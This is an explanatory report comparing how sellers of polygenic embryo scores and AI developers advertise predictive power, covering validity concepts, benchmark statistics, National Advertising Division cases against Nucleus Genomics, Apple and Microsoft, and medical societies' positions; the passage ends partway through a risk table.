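# Policing marketed claims of predictive power in polygenic embryo screening and AI evaluations

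## What the two kinds of claim say and what would make them true

Polygenic embryo screening is a service for people who have children through in vitro fertilization (IVF). A laboratory reads each embryo's DNA, a company uses the results to estimate the embryo's genetic risk of conditions such as type 2 diabetes or schizophrenia, and the parents use the estimates to choose which embryo to transfer. Some companies also score height and IQ. Clinicians call the service PGT-P; PGT-A is a different embryo test that looks for missing or extra chromosomes. According to *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, a survey of the industry on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Genomic Prediction announced the first baby selected this way in 2021, and Orchid Health, Nucleus Genomics and Herasight later entered the market.

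AI developers usually advertise a new language model by publishing its scores on several benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and the score is typically the percentage of tasks the model got right. Businesses consult these scores when they choose a model, and developers use similar tests as part of their safety assessments.

In both markets the buyer wants a forecast. Parents who pay for a diabetes score want to know about their child's health at fifty, and a firm that picks a model for its coding score wants to know how the model will handle the firm's own code. The seller usually produces the score, and the buyer has few ways to check it.

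### From adult DNA to an embryo's score

Every polygenic score is built from data on adults. In a genome-wide association study, researchers collect DNA and questionnaires or medical records from thousands or millions of people, then estimate how far carriers of each common variant differ on average from other people. Each variant has a tiny effect. *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (Porneso, 2026) gives a range of 0.1 to 1 millimeter per copy for a height-increasing variant. Prediction therefore requires adding up many effects. If b is a variant's estimated effect and n is the number of copies a person carries (0, 1 or 2, with at most one from each parent), the score is the sum of b × n over all the variants. For diseases, *PEStimate* (Klausner, Revital and colleagues, 2026) describes the score as a weighted count of risk variants. Careful developers then test the score on adults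 whose data weren't used to build it, to see whether high scorers are more likely to have the disease.

To score an embryo, a clinic removes a few cells, often five to ten, from the tissue that will become the placenta. The laboratory copies the DNA and reads it, and the company applies the weights from the adult studies. The calculation is the same as for adults, but the company assumes that weights that sort living adults will also sort embryos that have the same two parents and are still decades from adulthood. The blogger at Astral Codex Ten treats this assumption as common sense, but concedes that nobody has formally proved it and that a proof would take years to decades.

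### How a benchmark produces a percentage

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) breaks a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, an older benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school math word problems, and the metric is the share of answers that exactly match the key.

*Why benchmarking is hard* describes the choices an evaluator makes to arrive at a published percentage. It comes from Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently of the developers. For GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, the evaluator writes a prompt around each question, sets how much randomness the model may use, sends the text to the model, and runs a small program that picks the chosen letter out of the reply. Epoch AI compared four software packages that do this and found differences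 between all of them. When its staff varied the prompt and the randomness on one open model, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that chance alone could produce with so few questions.

The choices matter more when the model works as an agent, carrying out a task in many steps with tools. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 software problems; the model edits the code, and tests check whether the edit works. A program called a scaffold gives the model its instructions and tools and runs it step by step. Changing only the scaffold moved the score of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, by up to 11 points, and that of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15. Computing resources also affect scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, another coding benchmark, under six different resource limits,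 and the model scored 6 points higher under the most generous limit than under the strictest.

A second language model often grades open-ended work, and it may be a poorer judge than a person. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) cites an industrial benchmark on which automated graders reached 0.61 on a scale of agreement where 1 is perfect, while human experts reached 0.74 to 0.82 on the same sample.

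A benchmark percentage therefore describes a model together with the setup used to test it. Two developers who report the same benchmark may have run different tests, even if neither tuned anything to flatter its product. In early 2026, the US standards agency NIST was still asking for comments on a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which described consistent practice as only starting to emerge.

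### What each number has to get right

Medicine has three standard terms for judging whether a test deserves trust. Analytic validity is whether the test correctly measures its target, in this case the DNA variants in an embryo, which is technically difficult with only five to ten cells. Clinical validity is whether the result predicts the disease or trait in the people tested. Clinical utility is whether using the test leads to better outcomes than not using it. A test can meet one standard without meeting the next. A laboratory may read every variant correctly for a score that predicts nothing, and even a predictive score is of no use to a couple with only one viable embryo. *Prenatal genomics and autism*, a 2026 review, rates the validity of autism scores for individuals as limited, and its search found no prospective studies of their use in pregnancy.

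The vocabulary for judging benchmarks comes from psychology, where researchers needed it for tests of things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. Construct validity is whether a benchmark measures the ability that its makers name. Bean and colleagues use AIME, a mathematics contest that forbids calculators, to show how a benchmark can fall short. Its setters choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's success there would not predict how it handles larger ones. With 29 expert reviewers, they examined 445 benchmarks and found that 53.4% of the benchmark articles offered evidence of construct validity, and fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Predictive validity is whether a score forecasts performance outside the test, which in *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) means performance in real deployment.

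| Question | Polygenic embryo score | AI benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Did the test take its reading correctly? | Analytic validity | No settled term; depends on prompt, scaffold, hardware and grading |
| Does the result stand for what the buyer cares about? | Clinical validity | Construct validity |
| Does it forecast what happens later or elsewhere? | Clinical validity | Predictive validity |
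| Do people do better by using it? | Clinical utility | No settled term; studies of human uplift come closest |

The fit is not exact in every case. The worry about constructs hardly arises for breast cancer, because parents hope to avoid the diagnosis itself. It does arise for IQ, which is a test score, so every dispute about what IQ tests measure also applies to predictions of an embryo's IQ. In AI evaluation, a human uplift study measures whether people do a job better with an AI system than without it. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators from the ten-government International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, excludes both such studies and the interpretation of results from its scope.

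### How much of a trait a score captures

Clinical validity comes in degrees, and geneticists usually express it as variance explained, written R² or r². Variance is a measure of how widely people differ in something, and R² is the share of it that the score accounts for. For diseases, Klausner and colleagues use a long-standing model in which everybody has an unobserved liability and people above a threshold fall ill:

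liability = score + other genetic factors + everything else

The heritability, h², is the share of the variance that comes from genes of any kind, and no score can explain more than that. With the total variance fixed at 1, the score contributes r², other genetic factors contribute h² − r², and environment and chance contribute the remaining 1 − h².

Porneso puts the average R² for current scores at about 0.10, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.32 between score and trait. It does not mean that the score is right one time in ten. Knowing a person's score narrows the range of plausible outcomes by only about 5%, and many people with top scores for height are of average height.

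Parents face a further problem because their embryos resemble one another. In the model, an embryo's score is the average of its parents' scores plus a part that depends on which half of each parent's genome it inherited. A couple's embryos differ only in the second part, whose variance is r²/2, half of the total. With an r² of 0.10, the standard deviation of the score (a measure of its typical distance from the average) is 0.32 among strangers and 0.22 among siblings, in units of the trait's standard deviation. Picking the best of five embryos then gains about 0.26 standard deviations of the trait on average, compared with 0.37 for the best of five strangers. The gain is about 30% smaller before any other correction, and any estimate of extra IQ points has to start from the smaller figure.

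The R² itself may also be too high. In a study of unrelated adults, a variant that lengthens schooling is hard to distinguish from one that is merely common in families with money and books, so the score includes both. Siblings grow up in the same home, so the part of the score that reflects the home doesn't help predict differences between them. Within-family validation addresses this by testing how well the difference between adult siblings' scores predicts the difference in the trait. Geneticists expect predictive power to fall most for education and cognitive traits, where family background matters most.

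The sellers' answers to Astral Codex Ten showed that they have not all run this check in the same way. The blogger reads Genomic Prediction's own paper as showing that the company's scores lose about a quarter of their power to reduce risk, with very wide error bars, while its website quoted unadjusted figures. Herasight reported no significant loss for 16 of its 17 disease scores, and Orchid reported none for the seven it had published. A sample too small to detect a loss can also produce this result. The blogger is a customer of Orchid and Herasight and began the article at Herasight's request, and the article discloses this conflict of interest.

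Klausner and colleagues built a free calculator and argue that Genomic Prediction's overstates the benefit because it relies on unrelated people. They also found that every earlier model wrongly assumed that each transferred embryo becomes a child. Many embryos fail to implant or are miscarried, even when their chromosomes are normal. At a birth rate of 40% per transfer, a couple with five embryos can expect to choose between two potential births, which reduces the forecast gain.

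Accuracy falls further in people whose ancestry differs from that of the study sample, and most participants so far have had European ancestry. Most variants in a score have no known biological function. Many are markers for nearby DNA that affects the trait, and the link between marker and cause varies between populations. By Herasight's own figures on Astral Codex Ten, choosing among five embryos lowers diabetes risk by 47% for a European couple and by 29% for an African one. These are relative reductions, which look larger than the change in a child's actual chance of disease. Historical change also reduces accuracy. Porneso gives the extreme example of a schooling score built on sixteenth-century women, which would predict nothing today. Today's embryos will grow up a generation or two after the people in the studies, and nobody can yet measure how much less accurate the scores will be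 for them.

### What a two-point lead is worth

Benchmark scores have their own statistical limit, sampling error. A benchmark's tasks are a sample of the tasks its makers could have set, and a different sample would have given a different score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error, the typical size of this chance variation. For tasks that a model either passes or fails, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of tasks passed and n is the number of tasks.

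If a model passes 70% of 500 tasks, the standard error of its score is √(0.7 × 0.3/500), or about 2 points, and the usual 95% range runs from 66% to 74%. If a rival passes 68%, the standard error of the gap combines the errors of the two scores and comes to 2.9 points, which is larger than the gap. Two equally able models would score 2 points or more apart in about half of such comparisons. A benchmark would need roughly 4,100 tasks for a 2-point lead to be statistically significant at the conventional level.

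An analyst with task-by-task results can estimate the gap more precisely, because the same tasks tend to be hard for different models and comparing results on each task removes that shared difficulty. If the two models' results correlate at 0.5, the error of the gap falls to 2.1 points, which still leaves the lead unproven. But when tasks come in groups, such as several questions about one passage, Miller found that the proper standard error could be three times the naive one. Small benchmarks also have large errors. HumanEval, a coding benchmark, has only 164 problems, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives a standard error of 4 points for a model that passes half of them. Differences in setup add further uncertainty, so Anthropic advises skepticism about leads under 3 points on agentic benchmarks unless the setups match. Yet only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues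 reviewed came with an uncertainty estimate or a statistical test.

How much this matters depends on what the seller claims. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the fixed set of questions) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider population of similar questions). One model can clearly beat another on the fixed set while the evidence leaves open which is better on the wider population. A seller may therefore be right that a model "passed more of these 500 tasks" without having shown that it "is the better programmer".

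Adding more tasks of the same sort reduces sampling error but does not improve predictive validity. Patel and colleagues propose measuring predictive validity directly, as the correlation between systems' ranks on a test and their ranks on tasks outside it. Their evidence comes from a contest of AI agents for industrial maintenance, with 149 teams, a public leaderboard and a hidden evaluation. On planning, the public and hidden ranks of 20 teams correlated at 0.69, though scores fell by 11.3 points on average. On execution, with 13 teams, the correlation was −0.13. With so few teams, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.64 and 0.45, and Patel and colleagues treat the result as only suggestive.

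### How long a check takes

The two markets differ in how long it takes to see results. Doctors diagnose type 2 diabetes at an average age of about 45, so the results of a diabetes score sold in 2026 will not be known until the 2070s. Even then, parents will not be able to compare their child with the children the other embryos might have become, so only a study of many families could show whether the selection worked. For now, estimates come from statistical models or from studies that use adult siblings in place of embryos. Researchers can compare the choices that different methods lead to, but not yet the health that follows. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening*, a 2026 study of breast cancer scores, compared selection by score with the standard grading of embryo quality. The embryos that the two methods picked typically differed by only 10 to 12 points in score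 ranking, and what that would mean for a child's health is unknown.

An AI buyer can rerun a benchmark the same day, or skip it and try the model on real work. Epoch AI tried models on tasks from its own staff. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met on average 65% of the requirements that a human employee would have to meet, and that work of this quality would have been sent back for revision or discarded. They attribute the gap between benchmark results and performance on real work partly to designers' preference for tasks that are easy to grade, and partly to training models for the tests. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) covered six models, and none met the employee standard, including the two at the top of Epoch's own benchmark index. By then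 both of the models that led in October had successors, so the result of a buyer's check can be out of date within weeks.

### Advertising law and the overseers

Under American advertising law, what an advertisement claims depends on what a buyer would understand from it. An express claim is stated in words, such as "passes 70% of the tasks". An implied claim is an unstated message that reasonable buyers take from the advertisement. For example, a bar chart that draws 70 much taller than 68 may imply that the rival is a worse product, and an offer to rank embryos by IQ may imply that the top-ranked child will be noticeably brighter. The advertiser must have evidence, called substantiation, for both kinds of claim before making them. A seller can therefore quote a correct number and still lack substantiation for what buyers infer from it. Puffery is praise too vague to test ("our smartest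 model yet"), and the law does not treat it as a factual claim.

Several kinds of overseer apply these or similar standards. The National Advertising Division, the US advertising industry's own tribunal, hears complaints from competitors and recommends changes but cannot enforce them. Professional societies advise doctors. In December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine said, in a statement that Porneso quotes, that current evidence does not support the accuracy, safety or clinical value of polygenic embryo screening. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require evidence for some medical tests before they are sold. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) pursues deceptive advertising in any industry, often through a consent order, a settlement that binds the company's future conduct, usually without an admission of wrongdoing. Courts hear claims from buyers and investors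 who want their money back. Legislators have begun to write rules for what AI developers may say about safety. Outside testers such as Epoch AI rerun AI benchmarks but have no legal power over the developer. Government testers may have no more power than that. NIST's new AI Technology Evaluation, which tests models on blind data in fields that include genomics, is voluntary, according to Defense One (2026).

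## Nucleus Genomics' embryo advertisements before the National Advertising Division

Nucleus Genomics is a New York company that sells DNA tests and the software to interpret them. Kian Sadeghi founded it in 2021 while he was a student, with a fellowship from the investor Peter Thiel. It has raised about $32 million, part of it from Thiel's venture firm Founders Fund, according to *Nucleus, la empresa de embriones respaldada por el fondo de Thiel* (2026), an article on the Spanish-language Catholic news site InfoVaticana. In September 2026 the National Advertising Division recommended that Nucleus change or withdraw some of its advertising for embryo scores. The company said it would appeal.

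### From the launch to the subway posters

Nucleus Genomics entered the embryo market in June 2025 with Nucleus Embryo, which its press release presented as preventive medicine applied "to life's inception". Nucleus worked with Genomic Prediction, which tested the embryos and reported only on health. Parents could then forward the raw data to Nucleus, which added predictions for height, body mass index, eye and hair color, ADHD, IQ and handedness, according to Astral Codex Ten. By November 2026 the service covered up to 20 embryos and cost about $6,000 on top of IVF, according to *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ* (Komando, 2026). Nucleus also sold a $30,000 program, IVF+, according to a press article reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society.

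Herasight, a competitor, was among the first critics. When it began selling its own embryo scores later in 2025, it challenged its rivals to meet a higher scientific standard and attacked Nucleus most harshly, calling its predictions misleading and unreliable. Herasight's *Building Better Scores For Embryo Screening* presented the company's validation of scores for 17 diseases, including tests on siblings. It argued that customers can hardly tell whether a result means anything unless the seller validates its scores properly and is open about its methods. The argument is sound, but it is also a sales pitch, since the same post presented Herasight's own validation and told readers considering IVF that the technology was ready. Like Nucleus, Herasight had evaluated its own product.

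Sadeghi answered critics mostly with accusations against competitors, according to TBPN Digest's *Nucleus Genomics subway ad blitz triggers fraud allegations and a competitor lawsuit* (2025), a summary of technology news. In October 2025, Cordogan, Starr and colleagues, with Sadeghi among the 13 authors, released the preprint *Within- and Between-Family Validation of Nine Polygenic Risk Scores* (2025), which tested nine of the company's disease scores both within and between families. Herasight had demanded the within-family test, so the preprint was a more substantial response to its challenge, whether or not Nucleus meant it as one. Nucleus released the nine models under the name Origin and made their weights public, so outsiders with data on siblings could in principle repeat the test.

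Nucleus Genomics marketed Origin with claims that most buyers could not check. *Genomics Goes Public*, its press release for the launch, said that couples with just five embryos could expect to cut the risk of common diseases such as Alzheimer's, diabetes and cancers by more than 50%. This is a relative reduction, so if a disease affects 2 in 100 children over their lifetimes, halving the risk would prevent one case per 100 children.

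The New York campaign followed in November 2025. It reportedly included more than 1,000 advertisements in subway cars, at least 1,000 on the streets and dozens of panels in SoHo. The slogans were "Have your best baby", "IVF done right", "IQ is 50% genetic" and "Height is 80% genetic". According to TBPN Digest, Nucleus could not offer its service in New York State.

On its own, "Have your best baby" comes close to puffery, because nobody can test it. In Coast FM's *Genetics testing start-up offers to 'genetically optimise' would-be parents' babies*, Sadeghi defined "best" more specifically as using science to reduce disease risk and, for interested parents, to predict something like height. The two percentages are factual claims, and they are conventional estimates of heritability. But heritability is only an upper limit on how much variation a genetic score can explain. By the company's own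 later figures, its IQ score explains about 19% of the variation in cognitive ability. A commuter who saw "IQ is 50% genetic" beside "Have your best baby" could easily conclude that the test reveals half of what determines a child's intelligence. Nucleus did not state this explicitly, and its own figures contradict it.

In *The New Eugenics Companies*, the behavior geneticist Eric Turkheimer put Nucleus in the same category as Orchid and Herasight. Sadeghi rejects the word eugenics and says that Nucleus gives people information. *The Myth of the Designer Baby*, an opinion article in Scientific American, compared Nucleus Embryo to Theranos, the blood-testing company that collapsed in a fraud scandal, arguing that no major genetic markers exist for intelligence, longevity or many cancers. This is a weak objection to a polygenic score, which adds up small effects because major markers are missing.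 A better question is how much the sum predicts. Other critics accused Nucleus of using AI-generated customer testimonials and plagiarized white papers. Those allegations remain disputed, and they concern the company's honesty more than the accuracy of its scores.

### What the Division decided

The Division issued its recommendation on September 11, 2026. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* gives the fullest press account. The Division concluded that Nucleus's evidence did not show that the company could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest IQ in adulthood. It also objected to advertisements suggesting that Nucleus could reliably predict height, eye color, hair color and individual differences in the risk of certain diseases. The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026) summarized the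 finding by saying that Nucleus had overstated its accuracy.

Press accounts mostly describe what the advertisements suggested, so the dispute seems to have been largely about implied claims. The Division compared a message (this test can pick the brightest child) with the evidence and found the evidence too weak. It did not find that the scores predict nothing, and it did not rule on whether parents should be able to buy them. The objection about eye color fits this reading. A few genes account for much of the variation in eye color, and forensic laboratories already predict it from DNA with some success, so the problem may have been how certain the advertisements sounded.

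Radar Digital and InfoVaticana do not name a challenger or describe the studies that Nucleus submitted. BBB National Programs, the nonprofit that runs the Division, publishes case summaries but reserves the full text for archive subscribers and journalists who ask, according to its *Decision Summaries*. Parents would therefore have to pay to read why the Division found the evidence for a $30,000 program too weak.

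Nucleus disagreed with the findings and announced an appeal. News reports on November 7 and 10 described no further step in the appeal. In early December, CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* reported that the company still said it could offer predictions about height, body mass index, hair color, eye color and intelligence.

### The 14-point gap

Nucleus made its most specific claim about IQ in the same month as the decision, when it introduced a set of models called Vitruvian. Sadeghi announced that the intelligence model could "optimize" embryonic DNA by up to 14 IQ points. "AI is rapidly getting smarter," he wrote. "Now, humanity can, too." According to Radar Digital's summary of the company's technical document, the average gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring embryos is 14.3 points among ten embryos and 10.8 among five. Nucleus says it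 trained the system on more than a million people. It then tested the model on about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry in the UK Biobank, a health study of British volunteers, where the score explained about 19% of the variation in cognitive ability.

These figures agree with one another. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, and the scores of a couple's embryos have half the variance of scores in the whole population. The standard deviation of the score among the embryos, in IQ points, is therefore

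15 × √(R²/2)

which comes to 4.6 points when R² is 0.19. If scores follow a normal distribution, the highest of ten exceeds the lowest by 3.08 standard deviations on average, and the highest of five exceeds the lowest by 2.33. Multiplying gives 14.2 and 10.8 points, which match the company's figures apart from rounding.

Without the score, the embryo a clinic transfers would on average score midway between the best and the worst, so the gain from using the score is half the gap between them. Nucleus's own method puts that gain at 7.2 IQ points for ten embryos, and the same calculation gives 5.4 for five. Komando cites an outside analysis that put the advantage over an average embryo closer to 5 points. InfoVaticana's headline confused the gap with the gain, saying that the company's AI picks the child with 14 more points of IQ. The rules on implied claims are meant to prevent this kind of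 misunderstanding, although one headline is weaker evidence of it than a consumer survey would be.

Even the smaller figure assumes that the top-ranked embryo becomes a child. If each transfer has a 40% chance of leading to a birth, whatever the embryo's score, and the clinic transfers embryos in rank order until one succeeds, the average gain falls from 7.2 to about 4.5 points with ten embryos and from 5.4 to about 2.4 with five. About 8% of couples with five embryos would have no child from them.

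The computational biologist Lior Pachter, InfoVaticana reports, also objected that the 10.8-point figure depends on assuming that people do not choose partners who resemble them. He said this assumption is false for cognitive traits and contradicts the scientific paper behind the calculation. When parents' scores correlate, more of the variation lies between families and less among the embryos of one couple. The formula's factor of one half holds only if the parents' scores are uncorrelated. If they correlated at 0.2, for example, the embryos' share of the variance would fall from 50% to 40%, and the gap for ten embryos would fall from 14.3 to 12.8 points. Pachter's objection therefore lowers the estimate but does not invalidate it. The objection would matter less if Nucleus had measured the spread of scores among real siblings instead of assuming it.

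The result depends most on R², the share of variance the score explains. The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a post on a skeptical genetics blog, illustrates this with a short simulation of embryo selection whose only inputs are how much embryos vary genetically and how accurate the score is within families. In an earlier exchange, The Infinitesimal put the maximum accuracy within families at 14% for IQ and 4% for education, for a gain of 2 to 5 IQ points at most. Nucleus's 19% exceeds both maximums. Other estimates are higher. Gwern's *Embryo selection*, an analysis based on the science of 2016 and 2017, estimated that common variants could explain at least 33% of the variance in IQ scores, which would allow a gain of about 9 points from choosing the best of ten embryos. Selecting with the best score available in 2016 would have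 gained about 3 points.

*A new polygenic score for intelligence*, an article in the opinion magazine Aporia, reports that Herasight's IQ score had an effect of about 0.40 between families and 0.36 within them. If these are correlations, the score explains about 13% of the variance among siblings, compared with Nucleus's 19%. Part of the difference could come from how each company handled measurement error. Short cognitive tests measure intelligence imprecisely, which makes any genetic score look weaker than it is, but researchers can correct for this. In Gwern's estimates, the share of variance that common variants could explain rises from 33% to 44% with better tests. A buyer comparing the two companies' figures would need to know whether both made the same correction.

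The table applies the same arithmetic to both scores. The last column assumes a 40% birth rate per transfer, and none of the figures corrects for parents' resemblance to each other.

| Score and number of embryos | Best against worst | Best against average | Average gain allowing for failed transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus, ten | 14.3 | 7.2 | 4.5 |
| Nucleus, five | 10.8 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| Herasight, ten | 11.8 | 5.9 | 3.7 |
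| Herasight, five | 8.9 | 4.4 | 2.0 |

Herasight's marketing deserves the same scrutiny. Astral Codex Ten described its IQ predictor as adding 6 to 9 IQ points. The low end matches the expected gain from choosing among ten embryos with no failed transfers. A couple would need more than 60 embryos to gain 9 points at an accuracy of 0.36, so the high end must assume a higher accuracy.

Parents also cannot infer much about any one child from an average gain. Siblings' IQs correlate at roughly 0.5, so brothers and sisters typically differ by far more than their polygenic scores can predict. Even if all of Nucleus's figures are right, the top-scoring of ten embryos would grow up to have the highest IQ only about one time in four, compared with one in ten for a random pick. The lowest-scoring embryo would have a higher IQ than the top-scoring one about 15% of the time. These calculations bear on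 the Division's finding about IQ because one can accept the company's technical document in full and still conclude that Nucleus cannot accurately identify the embryo with the highest IQ.

Nucleus could reply that parents may reasonably value an average gain of a few points, and nothing in the Division's reported findings contradicts that. Claiming an average gain would be much easier to support than claiming to pick the brightest child, but the evidence would still come from models and from data on adult siblings, all of European ancestry.

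### How a case moves through the Division

Most cases begin with a complaint from a competitor, which often has the expertise and the motive to find weaknesses in a rival's evidence. The Division also monitors advertising and opens cases itself. Either way, the advertiser must show a reasonable basis for its claims. BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Annual Report 2025* (2026) notes that a fast track called SWIFT remains popular and that filings rose on a separate track for complex cases.

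Advertisers take part voluntarily, and some drop a claim before the Division can judge it. In August 2026 Quanovate Tech, which sells a fertility monitor, permanently dropped every claim that its competitor Procter & Gamble had challenged. BBB National Programs' *In National Advertising Division Challenge, Quanovate Tech Voluntarily Discontinues Mira Fertility Monitor* (2026) states that the Division did not review those claims on their merits. The case therefore gave buyers no finding on whether the claims were true.

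If the case reaches a decision, the advertiser is expected to say whether it will comply. It can also appeal to the National Advertising Review Board, as Nucleus said it would. In a dispute between two supplement makers, an appeal delayed the outcome by about two months. On March 16, 2026, in a case brought by its competitor Reus Research, the Division recommended that Niagen Bioscience change or drop health claims for a supplement. BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Recommends Niagen Modify or Discontinue Certain Tru Niagen NAD+* (2026) announced that Niagen would appeal. On May 21, a panel of the board again recommended that Niagen change or drop several of the claims, according to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Review Board Recommends Niagen Modify or Discontinue Certain Tru Niagen* (2026).

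The Division cannot enforce its recommendations, but it can refer a case to a regulator if the advertiser does not agree to comply. BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Refers Next Health Executive Physical Health-Related Claims* (2025) reported that the Division sent Next Health's case to the Federal Trade Commission in August 2025 because the company, which sells a package of medical tests called the Executive Physical, did not say that it would follow the recommendations. The Division did the same in March 2026 with Iron Rock Ventures, a supplement seller. BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Refers Iron Rock NAD+ Dietary Supplement Claims* (2026) described the next step as review and "possible enforcement action", so the regulator decides whether to act.

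A referral may therefore come to nothing, and the regulator may already have looked at the advertiser. In an older case, Cebria, which sold a supplement as a memory aid, complained that the FTC had investigated it and closed the case without acting. The company accused the Division of demanding more evidence than either the FTC or the FDA, according to BBB National Programs' *NAD Recommends Cebria Discontinue Challenged Claims for Dietary Supplement*. A closed investigation does not show that a claim is true, since an agency can drop a case for many reasons. But the Division can indeed ask for stronger evidence than a regulator would require, partly because it has no power to punish. The Division states in its notices that a recommendation is not a finding of wrongdoing.

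### A cancer test and two AI products

A March 2026 decision shows that a company can defend claims about a predictive health test before the Division. The Division had opened the case itself, to review claims by Viome Life Sciences, which sells a home test for signs of oral and throat cancer. According to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Finds Certain CancerDetect® Claims Supported* (2026), Viome had a reasonable basis for certain claims that its test could detect biomarkers associated with early-stage cancer. The Division recommended that Viome change or drop claims comparing the test's sensitivity with that of alternatives, and messages about diagnosing cancer.

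The Division found support for claims about what the test detects, but objected to claims about what a result would mean for the customer or how the test compared with others. Nucleus could probably also support a claim that was limited to reporting a score associated with IQ in adults of European ancestry, but that claim would be less useful for selling a $6,000 test. Viome also has an advantage over every current seller of embryo scores, because researchers can compare a cancer test with a biopsy within weeks, while a prediction of adult IQ takes decades to check.

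The Division has applied the same approach to AI products. In April 2025, in a case it opened itself, it recommended that Apple change its claim that Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for its phones and computers, was "available now". Apple had released some of the features months after the new iPhone went on sale, and had not released a more capable version of the Siri assistant. Apple disagreed with part of the decision but agreed to follow it. The Division could decide the case from a list of features and their release dates, without a theory of intelligence or measurement.

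The National Advertising Division's June 2025 decision on Microsoft is closer to the disputes over benchmarks and embryo scores. Microsoft had advertised productivity gains from Copilot, its AI assistant for office work, citing research in which 67% to 75% of users said it made them more productive. The Division accepted several claims about what Copilot could do but recommended that Microsoft drop or change the productivity claim, because the research showed what users believed about their productivity, not how much work they got done. This is a problem of construct validity, which the Division described as evidence that did not fit the claim and could identify without measuring anyone's productivity.

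Microsoft also agreed to comply despite disagreeing. To comply, Apple and Microsoft had to reword a web page or drop one statistic about a product with many other uses. Nucleus has more to lose because it sells predictions, and it chose to appeal.

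## The medical societies' judgement that embryo scores are not ready for patients

The National Advertising Division judged how Nucleus Genomics advertised its embryo scores. Since 2021, four medical societies in the United States and Europe have said that doctors should not offer such scores at all.

The latest statement comes from the American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM), the professional association of American fertility specialists. Its ethics and practice committees released *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* in December 2025, and the society's journal printed it in 2026. The committees call the technology nascent and unproven and advise doctors not to offer it as a clinical service. They accept it only in research under an institutional review board, a panel that vets studies on human subjects.

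The committees reject selecting embryos for height, intelligence or eye color as outside the scope of reproductive medicine and decline to discuss it further. Parents who want to know whether an embryo score predicts IQ will therefore find a rule against using it but no assessment of the evidence.

The committees do give reasons for their judgement on disease scores. They note that the data come mostly from Europeans, that living conditions change, and that many couples have few embryos. They also note that the scores account for only 5% to 10% of the variation in disease, and that a variant that lowers one risk may raise another. ASRM (2025) warned in its press release that the technology could give patients an exaggerated idea of what the scores can reliably determine. ASRM's members work at clinics that could charge for the test, so the society had little commercial reason to reject it.

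### The evidence each society would accept

Grebe, Khushf and colleagues (2023) set out the position of the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG) in *Clinical utility of polygenic risk scores for embryo selection*, which the ACMG published in 2024. Their gold standard is a prospective trial showing that children born after screening are better off than they would have been without it. They concede that such a trial is hard to run because most of the diseases appear in adulthood, and write that this obstacle "may be a sufficient argument against the procedure altogether".

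They consider within-family validation on siblings the next best evidence, and call it suggestive. It might not carry over to embryos that grow up in a different environment, or to children whose parents treat them differently because of the selection.

The European Society of Human Genetics judged embryo scores by a rule from public screening programs, which requires that possible benefits clearly outweigh possible disadvantages. Forzano, Antonova and colleagues (2021) wrote on its behalf, in *The use of polygenic risk scores in pre-implantation genetic testing*, that nobody had run a clinical study of how well the scores work in embryos, and that results could take decades. They called the practice unproven and unethical. The European Society of Human Reproduction and Embryology (ESHRE) endorsed that statement and rated the clinical utility of the scores as "low to non-existent", though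 it allowed that research might eventually show a benefit for specific groups of patients.

ASRM asks for rigorous data on efficacy and safety, and wants ethical and societal concerns addressed before clinical use. No trial could settle those concerns. None of the four societies says how large a benefit would be enough, so a company trying to meet their standard would not know when it had succeeded.

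### One case in 830 births

ASRM uses type 1 diabetes to show how a seller's figure can be correct and still mislead. Let K be a child's risk without screening and P the risk if the parents choose the embryo by its score. Then

absolute reduction = K − P

relative reduction = (K − P) / K

For couples of European ancestry, embryo selection lowers the risk of type 1 diabetes by 35% in relative terms. The disease affects only 0.34% of the US population, so the risk falls from 0.34% to 0.22%, or one case avoided in about 830 births. At Nucleus's price of about $6,000, parents would together spend about $5 million on screening for each case avoided, though the same fee also buys scores for other conditions.

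In *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*, Cohn, Barlevy and Lázaro-Muñoz (2026) reviewed 54 papers on polygenic embryo screening. They found repeated concern that companies stress the relative risk reduction and that patients do not understand how it differs from the absolute reduction. In some of the papers, they also found doubts that doctors understand the difference well enough to explain it.

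ASRM's example is close to the least favorable case for the technology because it combines a rare disease with an average family. Klausner and colleagues' calculator, PEStimate, shows how much the result depends on the starting risk. The table compares ASRM's example with three of their worked cases, and the last row applies their model to another case.

| Disease and couple | Risk without screening | Risk with screening | Relative reduction | Births per case avoided |
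|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 diabetes, average couple (ASRM) | 0.34% | 0.22% | 35% | 830 |
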